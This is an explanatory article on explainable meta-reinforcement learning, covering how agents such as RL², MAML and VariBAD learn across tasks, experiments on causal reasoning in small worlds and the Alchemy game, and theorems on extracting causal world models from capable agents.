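# Explainable meta-reinforcement learning: can agents that learn across many tasks state the causes behind their moves?

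## What is a meta-reinforcement learning agent, and what would it have to explain?

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts and collects rewards, trains on many related tasks until it can quickly learn a new task of the same family. Explainable reinforcement learning methods aim to show people why an agent acts as it does. This is harder for a meta-RL agent because it keeps learning after training ends. Two copies of the same agent may act differently in the same situation because their recent experiences differed, and both may be acting well.

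### Reinforcement learning and its cost

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each step, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Training changes the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

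Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of practice. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the best Atari-playing programs of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of nonstop play, while a human player had needed two hours. They attributed the difference to prior knowledge, which the program lacks at the start.

A task with two slot machines is small enough to follow by hand. Each pull of the left machine pays one coin with probability $p_1$ and otherwise nothing, and the right machine does the same with probability $p_2$. The agent has 100 pulls and doesn't know either probability. Each pull may earn a coin and also gives information about that machine, so the agent has to balance trying out machines against using the one that looks best. An ordinary agent trained for a long time on a single pair of machines would learn a policy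 such as "pull left", which is right for that pair but doesn't help with the next.

### Many tasks and two loops

Meta-RL replaces the single pair with a task distribution, which is a family of tasks and the probability of drawing each one. Both training and test tasks come from this distribution. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) did this with these machines in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. In each of 20,000 rounds, their software picked new values of $p_1$ and $p_2$ at random between 0 and 1 and held them constant for 100 pulls.

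Learning now happens at two speeds. The outer loop is the slow training across tasks that sets the agent's weights. The inner loop is the fast learning within one new task. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the outer loop a goal that comes to this:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, G(\tau_{K+1}) + \dots + G(\tau_H) \;\big|\; M, f_\theta \,\big].$$

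Here $\theta$ is the set of weights that the outer loop trains, and $f_\theta$ is the inner loop those weights produce, which maps experience to a policy. Each task $M$ is drawn from the task distribution $p(M)$. A trial is all the time the agent spends in one task, and $\tau_k$ is the $k$-th episode of the trial. The return of that episode is $G(\tau_k)=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. A trial has $H$ episodes, and the first $K$ do not count towards the score. The inner expectation averages over randomness within a task, and the outer one averages over tasks.

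For the slot machines, a task is a pair $(p_1, p_2)$, each pull is an episode, $H = 100$ and $K = 0$. The formula then gives the average number of coins that the agent collects in 100 pulls, over all the pairs it might meet. With $K = 20$, the first twenty pulls would not count toward the score, and a good agent would use them only to find out which machine is better. The formula measures only the coins collected, not whether the agent contains an accurate estimate of $p_1$, whether a person could read that estimate, or whether the agent could state it.

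### Three ways to build one

RL², which Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both proposed in November 2016, runs the inner loop in the memory of a recurrent network, a network that feeds its own internal activity back in at the next step. At each step the agent takes in the current state, its last action and the last reward, and updates its memory $\phi$ by $\phi_t = f_\theta(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, \phi_{t-1})$. Its next action depends on the state and on $\phi_t$. The memory persists through a whole trial and resets when a new task begins, while the weights change only during training. Nobody programs in exploration. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a score covering many episodes favours agents that find out early what kind of task they are in. Wang and colleagues froze the weights after training and tested the agent on 300 new pairs of machines.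 It lost fewer coins than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed strategies, but more than the Gittins index, a strategy proven optimal for independent machines. These figures average the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so they show what the method can achieve more than what it typically achieves. When the experimenters withheld the reward input, performance dropped to chance. In a larger version with 50 machines and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues' agent earned 438.9 coins, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network reached the Gittins level when they trained it to imitate Gittins play, so the shortfall came from the outer loop's training, not from a limit on what that kind of memory can do.

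Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) keeps an ordinary learning method for the inner loop and trains its starting point. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced a version in which the agent plays a batch of episodes with its starting weights $\theta$ and then takes a gradient step, $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(f_\theta)$, where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the negative of the expected reward in task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer loop changes $\theta$ to lower the loss after this step, $\mathcal{L}_i(f_{\theta_i'})$, summed over tasks, which requires differentiating through the update. The simplest policy for the slot machines has one weight $w$ and pulls left with probability $\sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The gradient of its expected reward is $\sigma(w)(1-\sigma(w))(p_1 - p_2)$, which is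 largest at even odds. With rates of 0.7 and 0.3 it equals 0.1 there, and a step size of 20 takes $w$ from 0 to 2 and the chance of pulling left from 50% to 88%. (A real agent has only a noisy estimate of the gradient, from the pulls it has made.) In the paper's experiments, simulated running robots trained with MAML adapted to a new target speed or direction after a single step based on 20 or 40 runs. Robots given ordinary pretraining on the same tasks adapted far more slowly, and in some cases did worse than those starting from random weights.

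Beck and colleagues describe a different weakness in each design. A MAML agent must finish its batch before it can change anything, so it may touch a hot stove several times, while an RL² agent can stop after one touch. But MAML's gradient steps are a general-purpose way to improve and can still work on a task unlike any in training, where an RL² agent often does badly.

Another design infers the task explicitly and is based on the belief state, which is the set of probabilities an agent should assign to the hidden facts of its task, given what it has seen. For the slot machines, this is a probability distribution over $(p_1, p_2)$ that starts flat and narrows as the agent sees whether each pull drops a coin.

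*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) gives the agent a belief network separate from its policy. The designer of the training tasks knows the true answer in each one (here, the two rates), so the belief network can be trained to predict it from the agent's history. The policy acts on the current state and the belief network's internal summary, and the agent does not need the true answer after training. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) does not use the answers even during training. Its encoder learns to compress the history into the mean and spread of a few hidden variables, from which a second network must predict past and future states and rewards. In a small grid with a hidden goal, from its third attempt on, the VariBAD agent matched an agent that was given the goal's position. Posterior sampling, which repeatedly picks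 one possible goal and walks straight to it, needed six attempts. The VariBAD agent gets stuck, however, on a task that its learned variables cannot describe.

### Four things one might want explained

Suppose an agent has pulled the left machine five times and won three times. It now pulls the right machine, which it has never tried. It has 95 pulls left, including this one.

Someone watching may want to know why the agent just pulled the right machine. Its beliefs about the present task do not explain the choice, because they make the right machine look worse than the left. With flat starting probabilities, a machine's expected win rate is the number of wins plus one, divided by the number of pulls plus two. That gives 4/7, or about 0.57, for the left machine and 1/2 for the right.

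The agent's learning rule accounts for it, in particular the value that rule places on information. Suppose the left machine's rate were exactly 4/7. If the agent could learn the right machine's rate for certain, it could stay with the better machine and expect about 0.66 coins per pull instead of 0.57, or roughly nine extra coins over the rest of the trial. One test pull of the right machine costs 0.07 of a coin on average. With only one pull left, the same belief would favor the left machine, because the agent would have no chance to use what it learned. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on a starker case with eleven machines. One machine paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh always paid between 0.1 and 1, with the size of its payment revealing which machine paid 5. The trained agent pulled the eleventh machine first, then the one that paid 5 for the rest of the trial. An explanation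 that mentioned only the immediate reward would make that first pull look like a mistake.

The fourth thing one might want explained is the set of training tasks that produced the learning rule. Suppose that in training the two rates had always added up to one, so that a good left machine meant a bad right one. After the same five pulls, the expected rates are 4/7 for the left machine and 3/7 for the right. Pulling either machine now gives the same information, because a win on the right counts exactly as a loss on the left would. The correct move is therefore to pull the left machine instead of the right, even though the evidence is the same. Wang and colleagues trained agents on either linked or independent machines, then tested them on both kinds. Agents trained on linked machines did better than the agent trained on independent machines when the test machines were linked, and worse when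 they were independent. An observer cannot tell from the test trial alone which kind of training an agent has had.

The four can vary separately. Agents with identical beliefs can have different learning rules (a greedy rule never tries the right machine), and the same rule can lead to different beliefs when chance outcomes differ. Humplik and colleagues show that the current state and the belief state together contain everything needed to choose the best action, so an ideal agent can ignore the rest of its history. An agent that chooses this way is Bayes-optimal, meaning it earns the highest expected reward possible given the task distribution and the evidence so far. Experiments are needed to determine whether the memory of a trained RL² agent holds anything like a belief state.

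Ordinary explainable reinforcement learning concentrates on what an agent does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by the target of the explanation, which may be one action, a sequence of interactions or a whole policy. The policy group includes 54 works in which the policy is readable by design, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, and 34 that fit a readable imitation to an opaque policy. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides the field by the part of the learning set-up that a method explains: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. For an agent with one fixed task, a decision tree from states to actions can explain the policy completely. Such a tree would explain almost nothing on the slot machines, because the state never changes and everything that matters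 is in the history. Saulières's scheme has no separate target for what an agent has inferred about its task, or for the rule by which it learns.

### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Asking why an agent acted means asking about causes. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces the standard terms with an example about exercise, age and heart health. A causal graph connects variables with arrows from causes to their direct effects. In the example, arrows run from age to exercise, from age to heart health, and from exercise to heart health. Age is a confounder because it affects both exercise and heart health, so the two would be correlated even if exercise had no effect on the heart.

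An intervention sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. To intervene on exercise is to assign people their hours regardless of age, which deletes the arrow from age to exercise and leaves the other two alone. With $E$ for exercise, $A$ for age and $H$ for heart health, observing and intervening give different sums:

$$p(H \mid E=e) = \sum_A p(H \mid e, A)\, p(A \mid e), \qquad p(H \mid \mathrm{do}(E=e)) = \sum_A p(H \mid e, A)\, p(A).$$

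An invented example shows how much a correlation can differ from a causal effect. Half of a town is young and half is old, and 80% of the young and 20% of the old exercise. Among the young, 90% of exercisers and 80% of non-exercisers have healthy hearts. Among the old, the shares are 60% and 50%. A survey of the town would find healthy hearts in 84% of exercisers and 56% of non-exercisers, a gap of 28 points. If everybody exercised, 75% of the town would have healthy hearts, and if nobody did, 65% would. Exercise therefore accounts for 10 points of the gap, and the other 18 come from the difference in age between the two groups.

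A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case had one thing been different. Dasgupta and colleagues compute it in three steps, following a method of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a heart score is $H = 100 - 0.5A + 2E + \epsilon$, where $A$ is age, $E is$ weekly hours of exercise, and $\epsilon$ covers individual differences. A 60-year-old woman who exercised for one hour a week scored 65. The first step, abduction, infers her $\epsilon$, which must be −7 because the formula gives 72 without it. The second, action, sets her exercise to five hours. The third, prediction, recomputes her score with the same $\epsilon$ and gives 73. The prediction for 60-year-olds in general at five hours is 80, which is wrong for her because it leaves out her $\epsilon$.

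A meta-RL agent involves two causal graphs. One describes the task, including which machine a lever operates and whether the two rates are linked. The other describes how the agent acts: rewards and past actions shape its memory, and the memory and the current state produce its next action. An agent could learn much about the causes in its task and still give a false account of the causes of its own moves. Researchers can easily intervene on the agent's own graph. They can replay the five pulls to the frozen network, change the third reward from a win to a loss, and see whether it still turns to the right machine. For the replay to give a true counterfactual, they must also hold the other chance events fixed, including the random draw that turns the network's probabilities into an action.

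### Kinds of explanation

A contrastive explanation gives the reason an agent took one action rather than another. For the sixth pull, it might be that the left machine looked slightly better, but the agent chose the right one because it was untested and there was plenty of time to profit from the result. Saying only that the right machine might pay well would not explain the choice, because the left one might too.

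A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a separate method to a finished agent. The alternative, which both surveys call intrinsic, is an agent built to be readable. Saulières uses the term "counterfactual explanation" for one that identifies which part of the input would have to change for the agent to act differently, and reports that methods of this type are under-represented in reinforcement learning.

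A faithful explanation gives the factors that actually produced the action. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The definitions of explainability that Qing and colleagues collect tend to focus on the listener. One measures how well people understand an agent's decision, and another how consistently they can predict its output. But people can predict an agent's output correctly from a false explanation. Suppose the slot-machine agent's move comes with the explanation "I tried the right machine because I knew little about it". Most people would accept that. But the outer loop might have produced an agent that changes machines after every fifth pull, whatever has happened, and on this trial it would behave exactly like the agent described in the explanation. One way to tell the two apart is to intervene, for instance by adding fifty earlier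 pulls of the right machine to the agent's history, nearly all of them losses, and checking whether it still switches.

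## Do agents trained across many tasks learn cause and effect?

Meta-RL agents can learn to act on cause and effect in small artificial worlds, including worlds they did not encounter in training. In a more complex game, strong agents did little better than random play until researchers gave them extra help. Most of these agents had no way to state the causal relations they acted on, and researchers had to train agents to do so.

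### A quiz about causes

Dasgupta and colleagues tested RL²-type agents on small causal graphs. Each graph has five nodes, and the arrow between any two of them has a weight of −1, 0 or +1, where 0 means no arrow. A node's value is the weighted sum of its parents' values (its direct causes) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With ten pairs of nodes, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible graphs. The agent can never see one of the parentless nodes, so that node may act as a hidden confounder.

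A trial lasts five steps. In each of the first four, the information steps, the agent picks one of the four visible nodes and receives data about it. The fifth step is a quiz. The environment sets a random visible node to −5 and tells the agent which one. The agent then picks a node and receives that node's value as its reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and just avoiding the node at −5 earns about 0. To earn more, the agent has to predict how the change affects the other nodes.

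The agent's network is an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, with 192 units. After training, the researchers froze the weights and tested the agent on 408 new graphs. They had excluded these graphs and every relabeled version of them from training, so the agent had to work out each one in its memory. They trained eight copies of each agent and gave each copy 1,632 quizzes.

### One graph, two answers

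The nodes are A to E. E is hidden and has no arrows. A causes B with weight +1 and D with weight −1. The quiz sets B to −5.

Someone who treats this as an ordinary observation will reason backwards from B to A. B is the sum of A and B's own noise, which vary equally, so the best guess assigns half of the −5 to each. That puts A at −2.5 and D, which is minus A, at +2.5. But the quiz is an intervention, which cuts the arrow from A to B, so B's value reveals nothing about A. A stays near its usual average of 0, and so does D:

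$$\mathbb{E}[D \mid B=-5] = -\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+0.1^2}\,(-5) = +2.5, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D \mid \mathrm{do}(B=-5)] = 0.$$

With only these two arrows, the mistake costs nothing. A reasoner who relies on correlation picks D, expects 2.5 and gets about 0, but no other node would have paid more. Now suppose that A, B and D all cause C, with weights +1, −1 and −1, so that C equals A − B − D plus noise. The predictions become:

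| Node | B = −5 as an observation | B = −5 as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5 | 0 |
| B | −5 | −5 |
| C | 0 | +5 |
| D | +2.5 | 0 |

The correlational reasoner still picks D and gets about 0. The causal reasoner picks C and gets about 5.

### What the agents learned from different data

Dasgupta and colleagues ran three experiments, which differed in the data that the agent received before the quiz. In the first, the data were purely observational. At each information step, the main agent could ask for a case in which a node of its choice happened to equal 5. In the example, a case with B at 5 would come with A near 2.5, because nothing has cut the arrow between them. (B has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so someone watching the real system would never see such a case. The simulator calculates it.)

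The researchers compared this agent's score with the best score possible from correlations alone. They got the second score from a program that was given the exact joint distribution of the nodes and treated the −5 in the quiz as an observation. The agent scored higher, though it had seen only four samples (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two were really equal). It scored higher only in quizzes where the node at −5 had a parent. A node without parents has no incoming arrow to cut, so correlational and causal reasoning give the same answer.

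However, the quiz was always an intervention, and its rewards shaped the network's weights throughout training. The agent therefore learned what interventions do from this outer loop, not from observation alone, and then applied this knowledge to new graphs that it had only observed. Agents that watched the nodes without asking for particular cases earned less but still learned something, and they learned more when they could watch for longer. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) later reported that learners can pick up strategies for experimenting from purely passive data, particularly when explanations come with the data.

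In the second experiment, the agent's choice at each information step actually set the node to 5. Suppose A is the hidden node and C is left out. D might equal −A plus noise, as before, or A − B plus noise. B and D have the same spread and correlation in both cases, so no amount of observation can tell the two graphs apart. But with B set to −5, D averages 0 if it equals −A and +5 if it equals A − B. An agent that sets B to 5 during the information steps can tell which graph it has, because D will be near 0 in the first case and near −5 in the second.

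Across all quizzes, the intervening agent did only slightly better than the observing one (p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). It did clearly better only in quizzes where the node at −5 shared a hidden cause with another node (p = 10⁻⁵).

In the third experiment, agents answered a counterfactual question about which node would have been highest at the last information step if the environment had set the quiz node to −5 then. The simulator reused the noise from that step in the quiz, so an agent could infer each node's noise from what it had just seen (the abduction step in Pearl's method) and use it in the quiz. The noise was small, so it mattered mainly when two nodes tied for the highest average. If the tied nodes have independent noise, knowing which had the higher noise adds only about 0.06 to the expected reward. Even so, the agent trained on these questions earned more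 reward than the agent from the second experiment (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵), and all of the gain came from quizzes with ties.

These splits are better evidence than the averages because the gains appeared only where causal reasoning changes the best choice. A larger memory or a better training run would have raised scores everywhere.

The evidence that the agents learned to design good experiments is weaker. In all three experiments, agents that chose their own nodes outscored agents that received random ones, and Dasgupta and colleagues take this as a sign of skilled data collection. But an agent that had only learned not to pick the same node twice would also have beaten random choice, because four random picks cover all four visible nodes only 9% of the time.

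The agents ranked in the same order on six-node graphs, of which there are about 14 million. Intervening still worked better than observing when the effects were nonlinear instead of linear.

These agents could not have stated what they had learned, because they could output only eight actions, one for each visible node in the information steps and one for each in the quiz. Dasgupta and colleagues inferred causal reasoning from the agents' choices alone. They did not look for a causal model inside the network, though some theorems imply that a sufficiently capable agent must have one.

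### When actions are not interventions

In the quiz, the agent can press a button to set B to 5. A robot has no such button and has to find out which arm movements flip the switch. *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* (Lansdell, 2020) studied this problem with a similar meta-RL agent.

Lansdell began with a simpler task, in which three variables switch on and off like lights. In a chain, the first light turns on the second, which turns on the third. In a delayed fork, the first light turns on the second after one step and the third after two. The lights usually come on in the same order either way, but turning on the second by hand distinguishes the two structures, because the third will follow only in the chain. The agent earned a reward for naming the right structure at the end of the trial. It learned this within a few thousand trials if it could switch the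 lights itself, or if it could see when something outside the system had switched them. It also succeeded when Lansdell replaced the lights with blurred pixels in a small image. In that version, an agent that saw the effects of outside switching but not when it happened needed close to 50,000 trials. An agent that saw only the undisturbed lights never learned.

The harder test is an escape room on a five-by-five grid. For 20 steps, the agent can only watch a white box move at random among three buttons, one of which opens a door. It then has 10 steps to steer its own gray box to the right button and on to the door, too few to try every button. After about 200,000 training trials, the agent usually succeeded. It could not have succeeded by copying the white box, whose path was random.

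This shows that an agent can use what it has watched to guide its own movements. It is weaker evidence of causal reasoning than the quiz, because the escape room has no confounder. The button the box touches just before the door opens is the one that opens it, so an agent relying on correlation would do equally well. Lansdell also notes that the task does not test whether an agent can manipulate one object in isolation, which is part of what makes an action an intervention.

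### Alchemy: a richer world

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduces a game with far more hidden structure. Each game has ten rounds, and each round offers three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion may change the stone's size, color or shape, and with it the stone's value, which is −3, −1, +1 or +15 points. The player scores the value of each stone it drops in the cauldron. The potions' effects depend on a hidden "chemistry", one of 167,424, which stays the same for all ten rounds and changes between games.

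Some rules hold in every game. Only eight kinds of stone can occur in any one game, and they form the corners of a cube. Potions move stones along the cube's edges, each in one direction only. Potions come in pairs with opposite effects, so if the red potion makes small stones large, the green one makes large stones small. A player that has learned these rules needs only a few dips to work out a new chemistry.

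The researchers trained two strong agents, V-MPO and IMPALA, on a 3D version of the game. They also trained V-MPO on a symbolic version, which replaces the images with a list of features and lets the agent place a stone in a potion with a single action. They compared the agents with three hand-written players. The oracle is given the chemistry from the start. The ideal observer tracks every chemistry that fits the evidence so far and plans accordingly. The random player dips a stone in random potions until the stone is worth 15 points, then starts on another.

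| Player | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| V-MPO, 3D version | 156.2 |
| V-MPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random player | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D version | 140.2 |

The ideal observer scores only about four points lower than it would if it already knew the chemistry. The symbolic V-MPO agent, after training on a billion games, scored just 7% of the way from the random player to the ideal observer.

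Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the failure. The agent did no better on the symbolic version, so vision and motor control could not explain it. The agent's dips revealed enough for an ideal observer to identify the chemistry almost completely, but the agent did not use this information, and it went through as many potions in the last round as in the first. The researchers also wrote two simple model players, one with built-in knowledge of the opposite pairs and one without. The agent's moves fitted the second player better.

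The researchers gave the unsuccessful symbolic agent extra inputs to find out what it lacked. When they gave it the true chemistry, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's. When they gave it only the ideal observer's belief state, its score rose nearly as much. It then used fewer potions as the game went on, and its moves matched those of the player that knew about the pairs. So the agent could plan well once it had the right beliefs, but it had not learned to form them.

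The researchers also improved the agent by training it to predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present and which chemistry was in force. With these extra tasks, the symbolic agent came close to the ideal observer without any special information at test time. The same kind of network could therefore learn the structure, but reward alone had not been enough to teach it. One likely reason is that blind dipping already earns half of the ideal score, while a player that starts to experiment gains little until it can also use the results. In the quiz of Dasgupta and colleagues, by contrast, an agent that ignores causes earns nothing.

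A later success also came from learning to predict. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers, 2022) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict what the symbolic game would show next. The network learned from a million games of random play. To choose a move, a separate search procedure used it to simulate possible sequences of moves. The system scored 251.5 when the search could grow its tree of possibilities 10,000 times per move, but only 79.3, well below the random player, when it was limited to 100. Its outer loop trained predictions, whereas V-MPO's trained a policy. The network can therefore predict what stone would result from putting a given stone into a given potion, but it doesn't state a rule about potions.

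Language models have also played Alchemy, relying on what they learned from text rather than on meta-RL training on the game. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) tested four models, since superseded, on a text version, with ten games per condition. Without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini beat the random player, but none of the four improved significantly from the first round to the later ones. Gemini seems to have worked out enough in the first round to play well from the start. When the researchers asked the models to summarize their observations after each round, all except o4-mini improved over the game. Putting the evidence into words apparently helped them use it. The experiment measured scores, so it doesn't show whether the summaries gave the real reasons for the models' later moves.

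Researchers still use the game. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) reduces it to pure experimentation. The agent may combine any stone with any potion at every step and must discover the rules. One type of stone gives random results, so a learner that seeks out surprises can get stuck testing it.

### Agents that output a causal graph

An agent can learn to state a causal structure if its reward depends on the statement. In *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery*, Sauter, Acar and François-Lavet (2022) let a recurrent agent intervene on a variable or just observe, and add, delete or reverse an arrow in a graph that serves as its current answer. At the end of the trial, the agent loses one point for every missing arrow and one for every surplus arrow, so a reversed arrow loses it two points. During training it also gets a small bonus for intervening.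 Its weights stay frozen at test time, as in RL².

The first test used two worlds that look identical to an observer. In one, $X_0$ causes both $X_1$ and $X_2$; in the other, $X_0$ causes $X_1$, which causes $X_2$. An agent can tell them apart only by intervening on $X_1$. With the bonus turned off for this test, the agent still learned to intervene on $X_1$ and then draw the right graph every time.

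The agent was less accurate on graphs outside its training set. In 50 test cases with three variables, it made 1.28 errors on average, while three established methods of causal discovery, NOTEARS, DCDI and ENCO, made 2.50, 2.94 and 3.18. Those scores are easy to beat, however, because a causal graph on three variables has at most three arrows. An answer with no arrows can therefore never contain more than three errors, which is fewer than ENCO's average. Sauter and colleagues found ENCO's result unexpected, and it improved to 2.40 with smaller samples. With four variables, the agent averaged 3.60 errors and the best other method 3.72. An answer with no arrows would average 3.71 errors over all 543 possible graphs on four variables. This comparison is rough, since the test cases may have had more or fewer arrows than average, but it suggests that the agent had learned little about graphs of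 that size.

Interventions clearly helped. On three variables, errors rose from 1.28 to 2.6 in a version trained with observation alone. That is about the same as NOTEARS, which also relies only on observation.

The quiz agent built by Dasgupta and colleagues uses causal relations to earn rewards but cannot output them. Sauter and colleagues' agent can output them as a graph, though it never has to use the finished graph. Its trainer also had to know the true graph of every training world, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but hard elsewhere.

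*Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Annadani, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy only to choose interventions and uses a separate method to infer the causal graph from the results. The policy also worked on problems with more variables than those in its training, including in a simulator of gene activity. *CORE* (2024) trains one agent to do both jobs, and reports that learning to choose interventions also helps the agent learn to build the graph. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025), agents intervene to explore worlds whose causal graph changes with the context.

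In all this work, the graph describes the agent's world, not the agent itself. In the three-variable worlds, Sauter and colleagues' agent averaged 17 interventions per trial, with 64% on the first variable, 36% on the third and none on the second. The graphs it drew didn't show why. The researchers checked versions of the network saved earlier in training and found that these did intervene on the second variable. They suspect the agent stopped because of the mix of graphs it was trained on.

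## Must a capable agent contain a causal model that can be extracted?

A sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its world, in the sense that an outsider could reconstruct one from its choices. Researchers at Google DeepMind proved this for agents that cope with changes in their environment and, separately, for agents that can pursue many goals. But meta-RL agents generally do not meet the conditions of these proofs, and the proofs do not show that an agent uses such a model or could describe it.

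*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "world model" for many things, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. The two theorems define the term narrowly, one as a causal graph with its probabilities and the other as the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

### Agents that cope with a changed world

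Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a doctor deciding whether to give a painkiller. The payoff depends on the decision and on variables in the environment, which may cause one another. The environment can shift when someone intervenes on any of these variables, for instance by curing a disease. A shift may also be a random choice among several interventions. The agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible.

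Suppose the agent knows which shift has occurred and keeps its regret below $\delta$ for every such shift. Its choices then determine an approximate causal graph, with probabilities, for all the variables that affect the payoff. The error in each probability satisfies

$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta), \qquad \gamma(0)=0,$$

where $v_i$ is the value of a variable, $\mathrm{pa}_i$ the values of its direct causes, $P$ the true probability and $P'$ the recovered one. For small $\delta$, the bound $\gamma(\delta)$ grows in proportion to $\delta$. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse: an approximate causal model is enough to keep regret low under these shifts.

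The theorem requires that the decision not change the variables that determine the payoff. The best decision must also depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise one fixed choice would be best under every shift. Whoever extracts the model must know the payoff function. The result holds only for "almost all" environments, because an exact coincidence can make a variable undetectable, for example when it changes the spread of payoffs but never their average.

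The proof works by finding where the agent switches from one decision to the other. In an invented example with two diseases, X and Y, giving a painkiller once X is cured gains 3 points if the patient has Y and loses 1 point if not. The unknown is $p$, the probability that a patient has Y after someone has cured X.

1. If everyone on a ward has had X cured, the painkiller is worth $3p-(1-p)=4p-1$ points on average.
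2. If everyone has had both diseases cured, it loses 1 point for certain.
3. Now mix the two. With probability $q$ a patient has had only X cured, and otherwise both. The painkiller is worth $q(4p-1)-(1-q)=4pq-1$.
4. Raise $q$ from 0 until the doctor starts to prescribe. A perfect doctor switches when $4pq=1$, so a switch at $q=0.5$ means that $p=0.5$.

(If $p$ is below 1/4, the doctor never prescribes, and the second ward should be one where everyone has Y.) The observer then repeats the procedure on wards where every patient has been given X. If the probability of Y differs, X affects Y. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the intuition for larger graphs: the agent must know how the direct causes of the payoff work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

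A doctor with a regret of up to 0.2 points might not switch at exactly the right place. If an observer saw this doctor switch at $q=0.5$, they would know only that the painkiller's average worth there, $2p-1$, is within 0.2 points of zero, so $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state in full. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

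The agent receives a goal as input and does not randomize its actions. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.3$, the estimate drawn from a perfect agent at depth 101 is off by at most 0.065. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one gives the same bound at depth 1,001, so longer goals can make up for poor performance. The bound is weak for rare events. For $P=0.001$, the error with a perfect agent at depth 101 could be as large as 0.0045, more than four times the probability being estimated.

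The extraction procedure offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes and closes again afterwards. Before pushing the door ten times, the agent presses a red button to bet that it will open at most $k$ times, or a blue button to bet that it will open more than $k$ times. Since the agent can always return to the closed door, only the results of the ten pushes are random, and the binomial distribution gives the best chance of winning each bet. A good agent presses the button for the likelier outcome.

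| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 5% | Red: at most 5 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue: more than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red: at most 3 |

The agent switches between 2 and 3, so the estimate is 3/10. More exactly, a perfect agent would make these choices for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pushes it would switch at 30, which narrows the range to 0.296 to 0.306. If $\delta$ were 0.2, ten pushes would leave a range of about 0.24 to 0.38. The observer needs only the first button press each time, so nobody has to carry out the pushes.

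The argument depends on goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices can't be used to infer limits on any transition probability if the agent is optimal only for goals that it must meet at the very next step. Such an agent can choose the best action without knowing how likely each action is to work.

This theorem also recovers less causal knowledge than the one about shifts. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer come on together. An agent can use transition probabilities to predict both after each action without knowing whether the lamp triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the lamp. An agent that has to cope when someone disconnects the lamp needs to know which one triggers the other.

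### Testing the extraction

Richens and Everitt tested their method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They calculated the best decision instead of training agents, and replaced it with a random one wherever the worse decision stayed within the regret bound. When that bound was 30% of the difference in average payoff between the two decisions, the method correctly identified which variable was the cause in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

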